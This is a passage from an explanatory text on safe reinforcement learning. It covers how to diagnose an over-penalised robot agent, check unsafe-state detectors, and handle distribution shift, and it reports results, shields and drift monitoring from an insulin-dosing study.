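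An agent that never fails but makes almost no progress is probably too cautious, though it may instead be unable to learn the task. To find out which, the designer should train it again in a simulator without the penalty. When Coursey and colleagues removed the fixed penalty in their robot-arm test, the share of completed tasks rose from 14 to 88 per cent, so the arm could learn the tasks and the penalty had been limiting its progress.

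This does not show that the arm could have done the tasks safely, because without the penalty it often knocked over the mug. The next step would be to program or demonstrate a safe solution and calculate its return with the penalty included. If that return is lower than the return for standing still, the penalty is too large or also applies to harmless states. If it is higher, training missed a better solution, and demonstrations or more exploration may help. If nobody can find a safe solution, the task may conflict with the safety rule.

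When the recorded cost is low but people can see damage, the designer can start by checking the detector of unsafe states. One way is to stage a known accident, for instance by pushing a padded dummy into the robot's path, and follow the signal through the program. If the sensor does not react, it is faulty or in the wrong place. If it reacts but the cost stays at zero, the cost function leaves out this kind of harm. If the program records the cost correctly, the detector works, and the average is probably low because there were many harmless episodes and only a few very harmful ones.

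### When the conditions change

A test result applies to the conditions of the test. If the robot's wheels wear smooth after 3,000 successful test trips, the designer has no results for smooth wheels. A formal proof also stops applying when the real system no longer matches the model.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) measures how much difference such a change can make. The agents recommended insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. The researchers trained eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms on one patient for each age group and type of diabetes, then tested them on nine other patients whose bodies responded differently to insulin. They judged the agents by clinical measures instead of the cost used in training, so a flaw in that cost could not make a bad result look good. The table shows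 results for four of the eight. *Time in range* is the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and a higher risk index means more dangerous glucose levels.

| Method | Time in range: training patient | New patients | Risk index: training patient | New patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
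| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The targets were a time in range above 80 per cent and a risk index below 5. Every algorithm except PCPO met both targets on average on the training patients, but none met either target on the new patients. Training on a single patient makes a large drop in performance more likely, but Kwon and colleagues trained on one patient because data on individual patients are often scarce.

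Kwon and colleagues also added a shield that forecasts a patient's glucose and discourages actions that would take it too low or too high. For PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, this raised the time in range by 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the type of diabetes. The shield treats a forecast below 80 as dangerous, although the clinical limit is 70, so it can tolerate forecasts up to 10 too high. They prove that if larger overestimates occur with probability at most α, an action the shield permits keeps glucose at 70 or above with probability at least 1 − α.

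The same condition can also be used to detect change during operation. The program stores each forecast, compares it with what happens and counts the overestimates of more than 10. If α is 5 per cent, it should find about 5 in 100 independent forecasts. An alarm set at 11 or more would go off by chance in only about 1 per cent of such batches, but in more than 99 per cent of them if the true rate had risen to 20 per cent. However, if each forecast covers two hours and forecasts must not overlap, collecting 100 takes more than eight days. A lower alarm level or a smaller batch gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. After an alarm, the designer should switch to a cautious backup policy and repeat the safety tests under the new conditions.

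This monitor can show that the forecasts have become worse, but not why. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* instead estimates the effect of hidden properties such as friction and mass while the agent is acting, and adjusts its shield accordingly. The paper warns that the method can give false confidence if conditions go beyond its assumptions or its training data cover extreme cases poorly. It recommends testing the system under harder changes and rare events before relying on it.
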